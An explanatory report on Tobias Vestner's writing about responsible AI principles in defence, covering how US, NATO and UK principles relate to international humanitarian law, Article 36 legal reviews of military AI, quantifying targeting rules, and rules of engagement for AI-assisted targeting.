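# Tobias Vestner on putting responsible AI principles into practice in defence

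## What principles have states adopted for military AI, and what legal force does Vestner think they have?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks ranging from logistics and planning to choosing targets. Since 2019 several governments, NATO and the European Union have published short lists of principles on how their forces should develop, deploy and use it. The lists usually go by the name "responsible AI" (RAI), a term that began in ethical guidance for civilian technology and that the United States brought into defence. They are policies rather than treaties, and the binding rules come mainly from international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict. IHL governs conduct in war, including whom a force may attack and how much harm to civilians it may accept in doing so.

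Until then, diplomats had concentrated on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), meaning weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. This is only a working description, because states have not agreed on a legal definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. RAI is much broader, and most of the lists cover a program that schedules aircraft repairs as well as an armed drone.

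Tobias Vestner is a lawyer who directs the Research and Policy Advice Department of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a foundation for security training and research, according to Just Security's *Tobias Vestner*. He has also been a reserve legal adviser on the Swiss Armed Forces Staff since October 2016, according to the CV published by the Graduate Institute (2024). Much of his writing on AI comes out of the Geneva Process on AI Principles. GCSP's *Responsible AI Symposium* (2023) explains that the centre launched the process to work out how responsible AI policies relate to international law. GCSP's *The Geneva Process on AI Principles* lists two workshops in 2022. Nineteen experts discussed the legal questions in June, and twenty-five worked through technical cases in November.

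### The American, NATO and British lists

The US Department of Defense adopted five principles in February 2020 and announced them in *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Lopez, 2020). NATO followed with six in October 2021 and the UK Ministry of Defence with five in June 2022. *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (Liivoja, 2025) compares these and several other lists. The table below adapts part of that comparison.

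| Subject | United States, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | United Kingdom, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying the law | no separate heading | Lawfulness | no separate heading |
| Effects on people | no separate heading | no separate heading | Human-centricity |
| Human responsibility | Responsible | Responsibility and accountability | Responsibility |
| Bias | Equitable | Bias mitigation | Bias and harm mitigation |
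| Understanding the system | Traceable | Explainability and traceability | Understanding |
| Working as intended | Reliable | Reliability | Reliability |
| Catching and stopping faults | Governable | Governability | no separate heading |

The principles require people to exercise judgement over AI systems and stay answerable for what the systems do. They must also take steps against unintended bias, which can come from skewed data. Relevant staff must understand the system well enough for their job, and someone must be able to audit its design or outputs. Developers must make a system safe, secure and dependable for its intended uses, and keep testing it while it is in service. Governability means that operators can detect unintended behaviour and disengage or switch off a system that shows it.

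The three lists differ mostly in minor ways. Under "Lawfulness", NATO's members undertake to develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including IHL and human rights law. The United States and the United Kingdom accept the same duty but don't list it as a separate principle. In his November 2022 contribution to the *Responsible AI Symposium*, a series on West Point's law-of-war blog, Articles of War, Vestner calls this principle unique to NATO. That is true of the three lists in the table but too strong as a general claim. Liivoja points out that the eleven guiding principles on LAWS, which the parties to a UN weapons convention endorsed in 2019, also affirm that IHL continues to apply in full.

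The British list differs from the others in two ways. Its human-centricity principle requires officials to assess how a system affects everyone it touches, including "targets of military action", according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). It also has no separate principle about switching off a faulty system, though it covers human control at length under responsibility. Vestner mentions Switzerland's principle of "Agility" as an example of an extra heading but does not explain it.

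### Which of these are still in force in late 2026?

The NATO and British lists of principles are probably still current. Liivoja treated them as such in May 2025, and by then the UK Ministry of Defence had issued a directive (JSP 936, November 2024 version) on how staff should apply the British one. That evidence is a year and a half old, but nothing suggests that either list has been withdrawn.

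The best evidence that the American principles of 2020 remain in place is *Artificial Intelligence*, a 14 October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The review describes RAI, in the present tense, as the approach by which the department implements its AI Ethical Principles. Neither of the two main American orders on military AI from 2026 cancels or even mentions those principles.

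Both orders do change the policy around them. On 9 January the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, issued a new AI strategy. In a passage headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to avoid models with ideological "tuning" and to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered the department's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. He also called for a "Barrier Removal Board" that would meet monthly and have the power to waive requirements not set by statute. The 2020 principles come from a secretary's memorandum, so the board could apparently waive them too.

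Defense One (2026) went further and counted responsible AI and ethical considerations among the "blockers" that Hegseth wants to remove. The strategy does not quite support that, because Hegseth's passage on blockers covers areas such as data sharing, testing, certification, contracting and hiring. Responsible AI comes up separately, as a term to redefine.

The second order is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, in which President Trump replaced the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its "associated guidance". The 2020 principles probably do not count as associated guidance, because they are four years older than the Biden memorandum. Some of their content reappears in the new memorandum, which requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the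 ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to what the 2020 list calls governable. It leaves out traceability, and the only bias it mentions is "ideological bias". Trump also instructed the department to update all its relevant policies to match. The American principles remain formally in force in a memorandum that nobody has publicly cancelled, but officials must now read them in the light of two later orders whose aims partly differ.

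### Similar headings, little agreed detail

GCSP and Vestner seem at first to disagree about how similar the lists of principles are. GCSP calls the principles "few, vague, and heterogenous" on its Geneva Process page, while Vestner calls them "relatively homogeneous" in the Articles of War post. The page is unsigned, so Vestner may not have written it, but both texts were written at the same institution about the same documents.

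The conflict is smaller than it first appears. Vestner doesn't dispute "vague". He writes that the principles are too general to serve as implementation measures by themselves, and he asks states to refine them. The remaining conflict is over "heterogenous", because he thinks that principles with different names tend to have similar substance.

Liivoja's comparison supports Vestner on the topics, where states agree fairly well, but much less on the detail. On human responsibility, the American and NATO lists call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", while the British one calls for "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised". A force might meet the first standard with a well-trained operator, but to meet the second it would have to set down in advance who can control what, and how. Singapore's defence ministry, in a 2021 list, extends reliability to cover bias and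 gives safety and robustness their own principles. No list Liivoja examined includes predictability as a separate principle, although the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed it as a standard for telling acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones. States have settled very little about how much judgement, testing or understanding is enough.

### Six links to international law

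This matters for the main subject of Vestner's 2022 post, how such policies relate to law. He finds six connections between the two.

Most basically, the principles have to comply with international law, because a state cannot use a policy to escape its legal obligations. Vestner finds no conflict with the law in the current lists, but he expects problems when officials put the principles into effect. For instance, a force may have to gather and share information to make a system accountable. If the state has accepted human rights obligations on data protection, they still apply, even if its AI principles don't mention them. Liivoja has a different concern, that the lists can oversimplify the law. A statement that humans remain responsible, for example, leaves out criminal law's complicated tests for when a soldier or commander is responsible.

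Then there is application. Legal rules are general, and Vestner thinks the principles guide states in applying them to AI. Accountability is his example: states should build liability and enforcement into the way they develop and use AI, so that international criminal law and military justice can still function. He makes a similar argument about human control. IHL contains no explicit requirement of it, he writes, because states codified that law before the technology existed, and he reads the principle of governability as affirming that human judgement is essential. (In the American and NATO lists the language about human judgement in fact belongs to responsibility.)

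Here Liivoja is sceptical, and with good reason. A phrase such as "appropriate levels of judgment and care" does not tell a commander when to supervise a system or how closely. Perhaps no general phrase could, since the control that the law requires depends on what the system can do and where it operates. Liivoja's best formula is that people must exercise whatever control they need to meet their legal obligations. That is correct, but it still does not tell the commander how much control is needed. The principles do help in one respect, by making clear that human control extends over the whole life of a system, from design onwards, and not only to the decision to fire.

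Vestner's argument about implementation is stronger, namely that some principles describe technical conditions for obeying the law at all. A system that does not work as intended, or that others can easily interfere with, may lead its users to break IHL. Liivoja reaches the same conclusion from the treaty text. IHL contains no rule that weapons must be reliable, but Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, requires "constant care" to spare civilians and all feasible precautions in the choice of weapons and methods. Nobody can take such care with a system whose effects they cannot anticipate. By the same argument, a soldier needs to know what a weapon will do when fired, though not the physics of projectiles. Vestner adds that the principles are not enough on their own and that forces need more specific standards and procedures, most obviously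 the legal review of new weapons.

A policy can also complement the law by going beyond it. Vestner imagines a state that believes IHL does not require strict human control, yet for ethical reasons forbids certain actions unless an operator is in the decision-making loop. Liivoja gives real examples. An AI system that tends to cause friendly fire does not violate IHL, which does not protect soldiers from their own side, but it clearly fails to meet the principle of governability. Britain's principle of human-centricity goes further still, covering effects such as the loss of skills among staff who rely on the software.

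These extras last only as long as the policy does. Vestner warned in 2022 that a state can change its national principles unilaterally, and that NATO's are harder to change because the North Atlantic Council adopted them by consensus. Events in Washington since January 2026 have borne out his point about national principles.

### State practice, opinio juris and political commitments

Vestner's last two links, clarification and shaping, both depend on customary international law, which binds states without any treaty. A customary rule requires state practice, meaning that states generally and consistently behave in a certain way, and *opinio juris*, the belief that the law obliges them to do so. To take an example that is not Vestner's, suppose nearly every armed force put an off-switch in its AI-enabled weapons. This would not create a customary rule if they did it only because it was sensible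 engineering, but it might if they also declared that international law required it.

Vestner uses "clarification" to mean that the principles offer clues about existing law and where states would like it to go. They do not express *opinio juris*, because states adopted them as policy. But he argues that a state that adopts principles commits itself to act on them, and that this leads to practice. He gives the example of NATO, where the commitment covers even allies with no national list of principles, and the alliance coordinates what its members do.

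States adopt principles more readily than they act on them. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (NPR, 2026) describes a GAO survey of ten officials, each working on a different American military AI project. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's RAI tenets, six guidelines from 2021 that grew out of the ethical principles. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said of the tenets' status, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day". The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of the ten were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps. Still, practice is patchy six years on in the country that brought the idea of responsible AI into defence.

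The principles would have a stronger effect if they shaped the law by contributing to a new customary rule. Vestner judged in 2022 that neither the practice nor the *opinio juris* had crystallised. That seems unlikely to have changed since, and a leading military power that redefines the term in a memorandum makes consistent practice less likely.

He also considers whether the lists that states adopted together, at NATO and in the UN talks on LAWS, amount to "soft law", a loose term for commitments that carry some weight but are not binding. He decides against the label because soft law has no clear definition and is not an accepted source of international law. He prefers to call these principles politically, rather than legally, binding. His best reason is that the states that agreed to them did not intend to create new legal obligations. An ally that ignored NATO's list would have to answer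 to the other allies, but would not for that reason alone have broken international law. A purely national list is weaker still, because a ministry that writes principles for itself has promised nothing to other states. Britain wrote that its own principles "do not affect or supersede existing legal obligations".

That conclusion looks right, with one qualification from Liivoja's work. A principle that has no legal force of its own can still overlap with a rule that does. A weapon that behaves unexpectedly and that nobody can deactivate fails the principle of governability, which is a matter of policy. It may also count as an indiscriminate weapon under Additional Protocol I, because its users cannot limit its effects. Article 57 of the Protocol also obliges users to call off an attack once they see that the target is civilian, and such a weapon makes that hard. By contrast, perhaps no rule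 of international law strictly requires traceability, although it would help investigators after an accident. Liivoja complains that the lists of principles mix legal duties, means of fulfilling them and ordinary prudence, so a reader cannot tell which is which.

### Is "responsible AI" an empty shell?

A harsher criticism is that the lists contain little to interpret. *'Responsible AI' in the Military Domain*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris that followed the first REAIM summit on military AI in 2023, quotes the researchers Vincent Boulanin and Dustin Lewis, who say the concept "appears to be more or less an empty shell". The post argues that this vagueness does harm because each state can define "responsible" to suit itself, and governments that don't want a treaty can issue a declaration to appear to be taking action.

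Calling the written lists "empty" is an exaggeration. The British principles require clear lines of responsibility before any deployment. The officer designated to hold that responsibility should refuse it unless satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to the risks, so an officer could turn down a system on those grounds. The criticism does fit the label "responsible AI", which covers such different policies that it has little fixed meaning. In 2020 the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI included minimising bias in algorithms and keeping their design open to audit. In 2026 Hegseth used the heading "Responsible AI" to demand contracts that permit "any lawful use" of a supplier's model.

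The claim that RAI obstructs binding rules is harder to establish. The post's evidence is that many people at the summit preferred voluntary codes, which does not show that their governments would have accepted a treaty without the softer option. Vestner shares some of the critics' premises, and the post cites him and his GCSP colleague Juliette François-Blouin, who found the declaration from the 2023 summit "relatively unspecific regarding concrete measures". But he draws the opposite conclusion and commends the principles as building blocks for later law. According to Liivoja, the UN experts on LAWS have been considering whether to include some of these principles in a new, possibly binding instrument, which is roughly what Vestner hoped for. Liivoja advises them to spell out what each principle means, because a bare list of "-ilities" would carry the vagueness into the new text.

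## How can armed forces check that an AI system is lawful and reliable before they use it?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires every party to the Protocol to conduct a legal review of new weapons before using them. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. This requirement is older than any list of AI principles.

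### Who reviews what

More than 170 states are party to the Protocol, but few of them seem to carry out the reviews it requires. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to do so. The United States has not joined the Protocol. It reviews weapons as a matter of policy and denies that customary law requires it to. Buchan thinks that even states outside the Protocol have a narrower duty to review weapons, because the Geneva Conventions oblige all states to "ensure respect" for IHL, which they can hardly do if they field weapons unchecked. That duty covers only IHL and applies only before fielding, whereas Article 36 applies from the first study of a weapon and covers all the international law that binds the state, including human rights law.

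The Protocol leaves each state to decide who conducts the review. The reviewer can be a standing committee, a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser, provided they know the relevant law. A state that buys a system must do its own review, whatever the seller or the seller's government has concluded.

Deciding what needs review is harder for software than for missiles, especially for decision-support systems, which only advise people. Buchan considers equipment that is not itself a weapon a "means of warfare" if it directly affects a force's ability to attack. By that test, a navigation program needs no review, but Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems used in Gaza, do. Lavender marks suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential targets, and Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets. People make the final decision in both cases.

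In *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Vestner and his former GCSP colleague Nicolò Borgesano look for an answer in the law on cyber weapons. Under that law, cyber tools need legal review if they can inflict harm or destruction, but not if they are meant for use below the threshold of armed conflict. Civilian software needs review once a force acquires it for use in conflict. The harm test fits decision-support systems badly, since a list of targets hurts nobody until someone acts on it. Buchan's test is better here, because a mistake in the list can kill people just as a fault in the missile can. As a partial remedy, Vestner and Borgesano suggest extending to AI the "software reviews" and "operational legal reviews" that experts have proposed for cyber tools of uncertain status. That would be useful in the United States, which reviews only weapons and weapon systems,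 so a targeting program that is not part of one could go unreviewed.

### Why the review has to cover the law of targeting

In a traditional review of a rifle, lawyers check whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether a soldier can aim it at a specific target. The review does not cover whether the soldier then shoots the right person, which falls under the law of targeting. Under that law's three main rules, forces must distinguish military targets from civilians (distinction), must not cause excessive civilian harm (proportionality) and must take feasible steps to avoid such harm (precautions).

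That division of labour no longer works when software helps choose the target. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, an earlier article by Vestner and Altea Rossi, then a programme officer at GCSP, therefore argues that the review of any AI system used in relation to targeting must also assess whether the system complies with the law of targeting. The 2025 post with Borgesano, which has the same main title, argues more narrowly that reviewers should include these rules when a system performs targeting-law assessments autonomously. The earlier position is safer because a system that only recommends targets can still influence the person who decides. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* likewise expects distinction, proportionality and precautions to become relevant to reviews of military AI, along with human rights law and space law.

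A reviewer who cannot predict what a system will do cannot tell whether it will stay within the law. Vestner and Rossi want engineers to address this through verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it does its job in the conditions where people will use it. Engineers generally finish this work before the legal review begins. But an AI system can apply a legal rule only after someone has translated the rule into technical terms, so a test of whether the software meets its specification becomes partly a test of whether it obeys the law. Vestner and Rossi conclude that the technical and legal assessments "conflate into one". Lawyers would therefore have to help write the specification and the test criteria instead of waiting for a finished product and a test report. For new guidance on how to do this, Vestner and Rossi point to the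 AI guidelines that states and industry are already writing, which would put the responsible AI principles to practical use in a binding procedure.

Buchan writes that Article 36 requires a legal judgement, not a technical review of efficiency or a check against responsible AI principles. Reviewers need a "good grasp" of the technology and close contact with people who know more, but he doubts that this will always be enough. A system might distinguish soldiers from civilians very well in tests without anyone being able to explain why, so its results may be partly luck. Its training data may be biased or incomplete. It may start to behave in new ways if it keeps learning. An enemy might also alter a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military transport. If engineers cannot resolve these concerns, Buchan thinks reviewers should restrict the system to defensive use, stable surroundings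 or direct human control, and reject it if restrictions are not enough.

Everyone here agrees that lawyers and engineers must work together, but there is good reason to keep their conclusions separate, because a system can meet a specification that misstates the law. An engineer can certify that a program mislabels 3% of civilians, but someone else has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. A merged assessment could hide who made that decision.

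Buchan also suggests a practical way to handle rules that depend on circumstances. He imagines an unmanned vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately otherwise. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which they may use the vehicle, rather than simply approving or rejecting it.

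### From the reasonable commander to a number

Vestner argues that translating the law into technical terms may change the law. He makes this argument in a working paper, *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner, 2024), which has since come out as a book chapter, *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanization and Objectivization* (Vestner, 2026).

Vestner starts by noting that the law of targeting is vague, partly because states prefer it that way. Civilian harm must not be "excessive", precautions must be "feasible", and a force must treat a person as a civilian "in case of doubt". The usual benchmark is what a reasonable commander would decide in good faith with the information available, which leaves a lot of latitude. A force that hands part of a targeting decision to an AI system has to turn this open standard into measurable criteria, because software needs someone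 to decide which data count and where the thresholds lie. The benchmark then shifts from reasonableness towards statistical certainty, which Vestner calls "objectivisation".

He expects this to affect more than the machines. Commanders who work with such tools will come to rely on the tools' categories, armed forces will find it simpler to use one set of definitions throughout, and allies will share their definitions. The treaty's meaning will become more calculable even though its text stays the same.

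Vestner's easiest case is doubt. A force might decide that 80% certainty that an object contributes to military action amounts to an absence of doubt. The threshold could vary with the situation, but Vestner says it can never be below 50%, because the uncertainty would then exceed the certainty. That minimum is hard to dispute, but 51% would still be far too low, because most people would say that a 49% chance of hitting a civilian leaves plenty of doubt.

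Proportionality is much harder. Armed forces already use computer-based methods to estimate how many civilians a strike may kill or injure. Vestner describes a model by Tomasz Zurek and colleagues that also compares civilian harm with military advantage. It breaks military advantage into items such as ground gained, disruption of enemy activities and lowered enemy morale, and civilian harm into deaths, injuries and damage to objects. It then gives the two sides numerical weights and incorporates probabilities. Vestner considers this a clear case of objectivisation.

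In an invented example, analysts expect a strike on a command post to kill four civilians, and they score its military advantage at 30 points. If each civilian life counts for 5 points, the harm comes to 20 and the strike goes ahead. If each life counts for 10, the harm comes to 40 and the strike is unlawful. Only the weight given to each life differs between the two cases, and no sensor or dataset can supply it. Someone must choose it, probably months earlier and without knowing anything about this command post. Vestner quotes a scholar who compares military advantage and civilian casualties to apples and oranges, and he cites the US Law of War Manual, according to which the comparison may not lend itself to quantitative analysis.

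A number can express the estimate of harm, but it can't replace the judgement that the harm is acceptable. Numbers could still help a little with that judgement. A force that wrote down the weights it uses would at least have to defend them, and software could warn a commander if a planned strike would cause far more harm than the force has previously accepted for a similar target.

Vestner's figure for precautions has a similar weakness, because it leaves out the number of lives at stake. He suggests that a force might treat a measure as not feasible if its chance of preventing civilian harm falls below, say, 20% and it conflicts sharply with military constraints. A warning with a 15% chance of saving 200 people is surely worth more than one with a 90% chance of saving a single person.

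Another problem arises where the law depends on what someone intends. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the Red Cross's disputed guidance, their act must be linked to the conflict, and that link often depends on their apparent intent. Vestner thinks software will infer participation from observable behaviour, much as in "signature strikes", where forces attack people whose activities fit a profile without knowing who they are. For wounded fighters, he predicts that systems will deduce intent from other evidence or disregard it. Deducing it may be defensible, but a reviewer should reject a system that disregards it, because that replaces the legal test with a different and easier one.

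Vestner is mostly predicting, and the weakest step in his prediction is the last one, from military practice to law. Other states cannot see a threshold inside a classified program, let alone accept it as an interpretation of a treaty, and Buchan notes that states tend to keep their reviews secret. Vestner concedes that states may prefer to keep their latitude. Joint operations are the most likely exception, because allies who share a targeting system would have to agree on its settings.

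### A classifier that is 98% accurate

An invented example, which comes from none of these authors, shows what a reviewer would have to do with test results. Of 1,000 vehicles in an area, 10 are military. A classifier finds 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. On average it flags 9.5 military vehicles and 19.8 civilian ones, which makes about 29 flags, of which about 20 are civilian. The supplier could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy, since the program labels about 980 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly. (A program that never flagged anything would score 99%.)

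Only 32% of the flags are correct, well below Vestner's minimum of 50%. By his reasoning, a flag without supporting evidence leaves doubt, so a force may not attack based on it. The next table varies the other figures but still assumes that the classifier finds 95% of the military vehicles.

| Military vehicles per 1,000 | Civilian vehicles wrongly flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are military |
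|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | about 29 | 32% |
| 10 | 0.24% | about 12 | 80% |
| 100 | 2% | 113 | 84% |

Engineers would have to cut false alarms about eightfold to reach 80% in the original area, but the same program passes unchanged in an area where one vehicle in ten is military. The reviewer therefore has to ask where the force will use the program and what share of the vehicles there are military. Intelligence staff may know that share only roughly.

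The harm done by the 20 mistaken flags depends on what a flag triggers. They waste some fuel if a flag only sends a drone for a closer look, but they kill people if it releases a weapon. A second, fully independent check of the same accuracy would leave about nine military vehicles flagged and, on average, fewer than one civilian vehicle. But an analyst who looks at the same blurred image is not independent, and Vestner warns of automation bias, the tendency of operators to trust a system's output too much.

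The reviewer would also want to know which civilian vehicles the program mislabels, whether the test footage resembled the planned terrain and weather, and how easily an enemy could fool it. Even when the program labels a military vehicle correctly, attacking it may be unlawful. The law protects medical personnel, so a military ambulance is not a lawful target, and an attack on a tank still has to be proportionate.

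### When must a system be reviewed again?

AI systems change after they enter service, through updates or continued learning. Buchan, like Vestner and Borgesano, uses the standard in the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert guide to the international law of cyber operations. It calls for a new review after significant changes, but not after minor ones that leave a tool's operational effects the same. For example, Buchan says a program that defends a state's networks needs a new review if engineers modify it to pursue attackers into their own networks, but a drone made lighter to save fuel does not. He rejects continuous review throughout a system's life, which Australia's official guide recommends for autonomous weapons. Vestner and Borgesano are more open to repeated reviews, even during hostilities.

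The standard works well for updates but badly for continuous learning, where many small adjustments may add up to a large change even though none is large on its own. Vestner and Borgesano admit that it is hard to say which changes are significant. A force could decide this in advance by setting limits at the first review, such as a maximum rate of false alarms, and treating any breach as a significant change. Someone would then have to keep measuring the system's performance in the field, but lawyers would not have to keep reviewing it.

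A force can also change how it uses a system without altering its software, for example by moving the classifier from the area with 100 military vehicles to the one with 10. British policy, which Buchan quotes, handles this better than a test of the weapon alone, because it requires further review after any change in a system's "use or capability".

Experts disagree about who should do these later reviews. Vestner and Borgesano commend Germany's practice for cyber tools, which combines the review with operational planning and the duty to take precautions. Under this approach, the military lawyers who advise the commander may be enough. Buchan doubts that a commander and a legal adviser in the field would have the technical knowledge to judge an AI system, or expertise in every applicable branch of law. He is probably right about first approvals and major changes. The German model suits the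 narrower task of checking that a planned operation falls within the conditions that a fuller review has already set.

Vestner and Borgesano also want to apply some practical aids from the cyber field to AI. Structured assessment frameworks describe a tool's design, technical features and performance in a uniform way. The online Cyber Law Toolkit offers hypothetical scenarios that help lawyers spot legal questions, and similar collections cover past incidents and state practice. Military "cyber ranges", where forces try out tools in simulated networks, could have an AI equivalent, though the authors warn that realistic simulation is difficult in both fields. The legal scenarios should transfer easily, but forces will still need testing to find out how often a classifier mistakes a tractor for a tank.

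### Testing as part of procurement

Good testing depends on what a ministry asked for when it bought the system. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue that states should build their legal and policy commitments into procurement from the start. Officials should set requirements that they can test and write into a contract, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols. The contract should also state what the supplier must prove and who is responsible for failures. The ministry needs its own capacity to test the supplier's claims. For the invented classifier, this would mean specifying the false-alarm rate and the test conditions rather than accepting a brochure's claim of 98% accuracy.

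Contracts cannot remove the limits of testing. Formal methods, which verify a system's reliability, are difficult to apply to machine learning, so engineers rely mainly on simulations and operational tests. Goussac and Boulanin say these give only a partial picture of how a system may fail.

Governments are trying to buy faster. Ukraine's Brave1 marketplace lets military units choose directly from more than 1,000 products. The products reportedly pass a legal and ethical review first, but few details of the review are public. Under its Replicator initiative, the US set out in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. A Pentagon directive requires rigorous verification and realistic testing of autonomous weapons, and Goussac and Boulanin could not establish how officials reconcile these requirements with such a timetable. The UK now aims to complete digital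 programmes within three years by delivering a basic version quickly and improving it in service. In November 2025 it also launched a pilot "AI Model Arena" to test models for performance, reliability, robustness and security.

Moving quickly need not weaken the checks, because a ministry that improves a product step by step can test it and require a legal decision at each stage. But it has to plan for this, and Goussac and Boulanin note that Britain's new procurement model does not specify how the country's responsible AI commitments fit into the process. In the United States, Hegseth's drive against "blockers" makes it more likely that someone will cut the checks to save time.

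Outsiders can rarely tell how thorough testing and legal reviews are. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) calls for a process to develop common good practices for both, and France has proposed that states exchange information about their procedures. States could do this without revealing what a particular weapon can do, and Australia has published its review guide.

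Even a thorough review has limits, because reviewers have to assess a system's normal or expected use and not every possible misuse. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Lavender and Gospel could in principle satisfy the formal criteria of Article 36, and that the greater problem is how Israeli forces have used them. Expected use can also endanger civilians, however. Buchan discusses a third Israeli system, Where's Daddy?, which tracks people to their homes so that forces can strike them there. The danger to families and neighbours follows from the system's purpose, so it belongs in the review, and he would have the reviewer require a careful estimate of civilian harm before every attack.

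## How can orders, training and clear responsibilities govern AI in use?

A legal review may clear a system only for certain places, tasks or weather, but most people who use the system will never read the review, so someone has to turn its conditions into orders. Vestner proposes doing this mainly through rules of engagement (ROE), the directives that set out when, where and how a military may use force or particular capabilities, and who may authorise it. He argues for this in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which builds on a chapter of his earlier working paper, *From Strategy to Orders* (Vestner, 2023).

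### What rules of engagement contain

ROE mix political, military and legal instructions for an operation. They usually give the commander general guidance and cover matters such as warnings before the use of force, specific weapons, and which military objectives the force may attack. They also state which commander may authorise which action. A government can make its ROE stricter than the law, for instance by banning strikes on bridges that the law would allow, but it can't use them to permit what the law forbids.

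Vestner writes that military legal advisers usually draft and manage rules of engagement (ROE), and can start from templates such as NATO's MC 362/1 or the San Remo Handbook. The Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, says in *Rules of engagement for military artificial intelligence* (2024) that commanders usually write them. Both may be right, since a lawyer can draft rules that a commander then issues. Lower ranks generally don't see the full text, and many soldiers carry a card with a simplified version.

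Forces use two other kinds of directive alongside ROE. Targeting directives restrict what a force may attack and explain how to keep civilian harm low. Tactical directives regulate particular kinds of mission or restrict particular weapon systems. This matters for Vestner's proposal because an order not to use a certain program at night would fit in a tactical directive at least as well as in the ROE.

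Doctrine, a force's settled view of how it fights, sits above all of these. Vestner thinks a force should decide in its doctrine whether to regard AI as a tool or as something more like an agent, and which tasks it will never hand over to AI. Rules of engagement (ROE) would then apply those decisions to a single mission.

### Why Vestner thinks ROE suit AI

Vestner argues that rules for military AI must be holistic, specific, and concrete yet flexible. By "holistic" he means they must cover ethics and politics as well as law and military need, including questions such as how much error a force will tolerate. Rules of engagement already combine several kinds of consideration, so drafters could add ethical limits for a given technology.

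The rules must be specific because an autonomous weapon needs different limits from software that manages health care, and the same program may need different limits in different uses. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Policy Implications of the Military AI Responsibility Contextualization Framework*, likewise observe that how NATO's principles are put into practice varies significantly with context. Rules of engagement (ROE) can differ from mission to mission. But ROE mainly concern force, and many AI systems, such as the health-care software, have nothing to do with force. Vestner covers these systems with the phrase "comparable rules of behaviour" but does not say who would write the rules.

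Rules of engagement usually come with a letter of authority that sets out which level of command may change which limits. Vestner thinks this would be useful for systems that keep learning, because a commander could adjust the limits as the system changes.

Flexibility is probably the main attraction of ROE, but it is also a danger. A commander who can tighten a limit when things go badly may also be able to loosen it when progress is slow, and outsiders will rarely find out because governments tend to keep ROE secret. The letter of authority could guard against this by letting junior commanders tighten the limits on an AI system but allowing only a higher headquarters to loosen them. Vestner does not propose such a rule, but it is consistent with his argument.

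### Sample rules for a system that suggests targets

In his Lieber Institute post, Vestner lists controls that ROE could impose but does not draft any rules. The table below gives his controls on the left and sample rules, invented for this report, on the right. The sample rules are for staff using a program like the previous section's classifier, which picks out vehicles as possible targets.

| Control | Sample rule |
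|---|---|
| Permitted zone | Use the system only in Area North, and only while intelligence staff estimate that at least one vehicle in ten there is military. |
| Permitted tasks | Use it to suggest vehicles, never people or buildings. |
| Form of human control | A targeting officer decides on every suggestion and must confirm it from a source that the system did not use. |
| Time checks | Spend at least ten minutes on each suggestion. Discard it 30 minutes after the time of the image. |
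| Pre-set limits | Block all suggestions within 300 metres of a site on the no-strike list. |
| Flagging the unexpected | Stop and inform your superior if seven or more of the last 20 suggestions turned out to be civilian. |
| Referral up the chain | Only the brigade commander may approve a strike if staff expect civilian harm. Only the division may loosen these rules. |
| Legal advice | Consult the legal adviser if staff expect civilian harm or the vehicle might be medical. |
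| Renewed legal review | After any software update, stop until the review office has decided whether the system needs a new review. |

The row on human control uses a distinction Vestner borrows between direct, shared and supervisory control. Roughly, under direct control a person operates the system by hand, under shared control the person and the software divide the work, and under supervisory control the software acts while someone watches and can step in. A decision-support system doesn't act by itself, so the rule has to govern how a person checks its advice.

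The seven-in-20 threshold is based on the classifier's figures. Where one vehicle in ten is military, about 84% of its suggestions are correct, so around three in 20 would be civilian. If the errors are independent, seven or more would occur by chance in only about 3% of batches. Where only one vehicle in a hundred is military, two-thirds of the suggestions are wrong, and at least seven errors are almost certain. The rule would therefore reveal a change in the area that intelligence staff had missed, as long as somebody finds out what the vehicles really are before anyone fires at them.

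Under the ten-minute rule, an officer can check at most 48 suggestions in an eight-hour shift, so a system that produces 200 per shift needs five officers. A commander with two officers will be tempted to cut the ten minutes to four, and the division should have to approve a change like that.

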